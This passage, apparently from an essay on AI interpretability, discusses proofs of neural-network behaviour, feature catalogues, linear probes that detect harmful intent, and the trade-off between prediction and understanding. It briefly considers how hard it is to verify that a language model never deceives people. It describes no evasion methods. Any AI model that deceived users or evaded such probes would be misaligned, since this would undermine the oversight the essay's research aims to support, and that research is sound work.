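Still shorter proofs take the worst value of each part of the calculation separately, instead of going through these cases one at a time. The resulting guarantee can be far too low. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number. For one value of that number the parts are 0 and 10, and for another they are 10 and 0. The sum is always 10, but adding the separate minimums guarantees only 0. If you know that the second part depends almost entirely on the shared number, you can add its average for each value of that number to the first part before taking the minimum, and guarantee nearly 10. In one of the short proofs, this step raised the guaranteed accuracy from 35 to 70 percent with hardly any extra computation.

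Gross and colleagues also estimate how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers someone would still have to get by observing the network. The count is about a billion for the direct proof, since the network gives 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. It is about 16,000 for the proof that guarantees 95.3 percent and about 8,000 for the 70 percent proof. On the whole, shorter proofs required more understanding, and among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher when the explanation matched the network more closely.

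The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate, because a proof must allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. If a hundred errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 10, but without information about the signs, a proof must allow for 100. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately instead of multiplying them out first. The worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, step 4 of the argument against catalogues may be true of any account good enough for a proof, even where a rougher account is short. Gross and colleagues suggest looking for guarantees about typical errors instead, which is close to what ARC is attempting.

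Yip and colleagues have since used the same approach on one layer of an addition network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend it as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, because accurate explanations give better guarantees and simple ones give shorter proofs. But these networks each do one exactly defined task. To prove anything about deception in a language model, someone would first have to define deception precisely enough to use in a proof. A proof based on a feature catalogue would also have to assume the worst about the remainder *r*, which is large in existing catalogues, so it would very probably guarantee nothing.

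### Prediction without understanding

Running a network on every input would measure its accuracy exactly but wouldn't show how it works. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that scientists often have to choose between these two kinds of knowledge. One example is software that reads signals from the part of the brain that controls movement and uses them to move a cursor or a robotic arm. For nearly three decades, researchers used a method that treats each neuron as having a preferred direction of movement. It assumes that the neuron fires less as the intended movement turns away from that direction, following a cosine curve, and that the preferred directions are evenly spread. Researchers now believe both assumptions are false, but the method worked and was easy to follow. Newer programs predict movements more accurately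 but are much harder to understand.

Chirimuuta draws on Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who imagine an oracle that predicts every observation correctly without giving reasons, and say it wouldn't count as a scientific theory. For de Regt, scientists understand a theory if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. A reader of the attribution graph for Dallas can do this for one prompt, whereas someone with 12 million labels usually has to run Claude to find out what it will do.

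The linear probe in DeepMind's test resembles the oracle, because it scores prompts for harmful intent without giving a reason. Its success is evidence against the catalogue as a detector, but much weaker evidence about which of the two gives more understanding. Marks similarly says that using a probe only to classify prompts isn't interpretability in the relevant sense.

Prediction and understanding don't have to conflict, though. The formula for the addition network is both easy to follow and accurate, and Gross and colleagues got better guarantees from more faithful explanations. Chirimuuta argues that people can gain understanding from a model that isn't literally true, as with the preferred directions. If that is right, a catalogue could help people understand a network even if some of its features are really pieces of a curve. Wilkenfeld would object, as would Kuorikoski and Ylikoski,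 because their accounts of understanding require accuracy.

The best reason for judging interpretability by its usefulness is that researchers can easily think they understand something when they don't. DeepMind's team could improve its reconstruction error for months without learning whether its catalogues were useful, which a practical test would have shown sooner. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that such tests will select methods that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the network. A commenter on the DeepMind team's announcement adds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used.

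How useful understanding is depends on the question. A company can block harmful requests with a probe that works, even if nobody knows why. But it couldn't find out whether its model ever deceives people, even with an oracle that answered correctly about any single input, because it would have to ask about every possible input. The proofs about models that find the largest of four numbers avoid most of this checking because the researchers understand the mechanism well enough to know which inputs they can skip.
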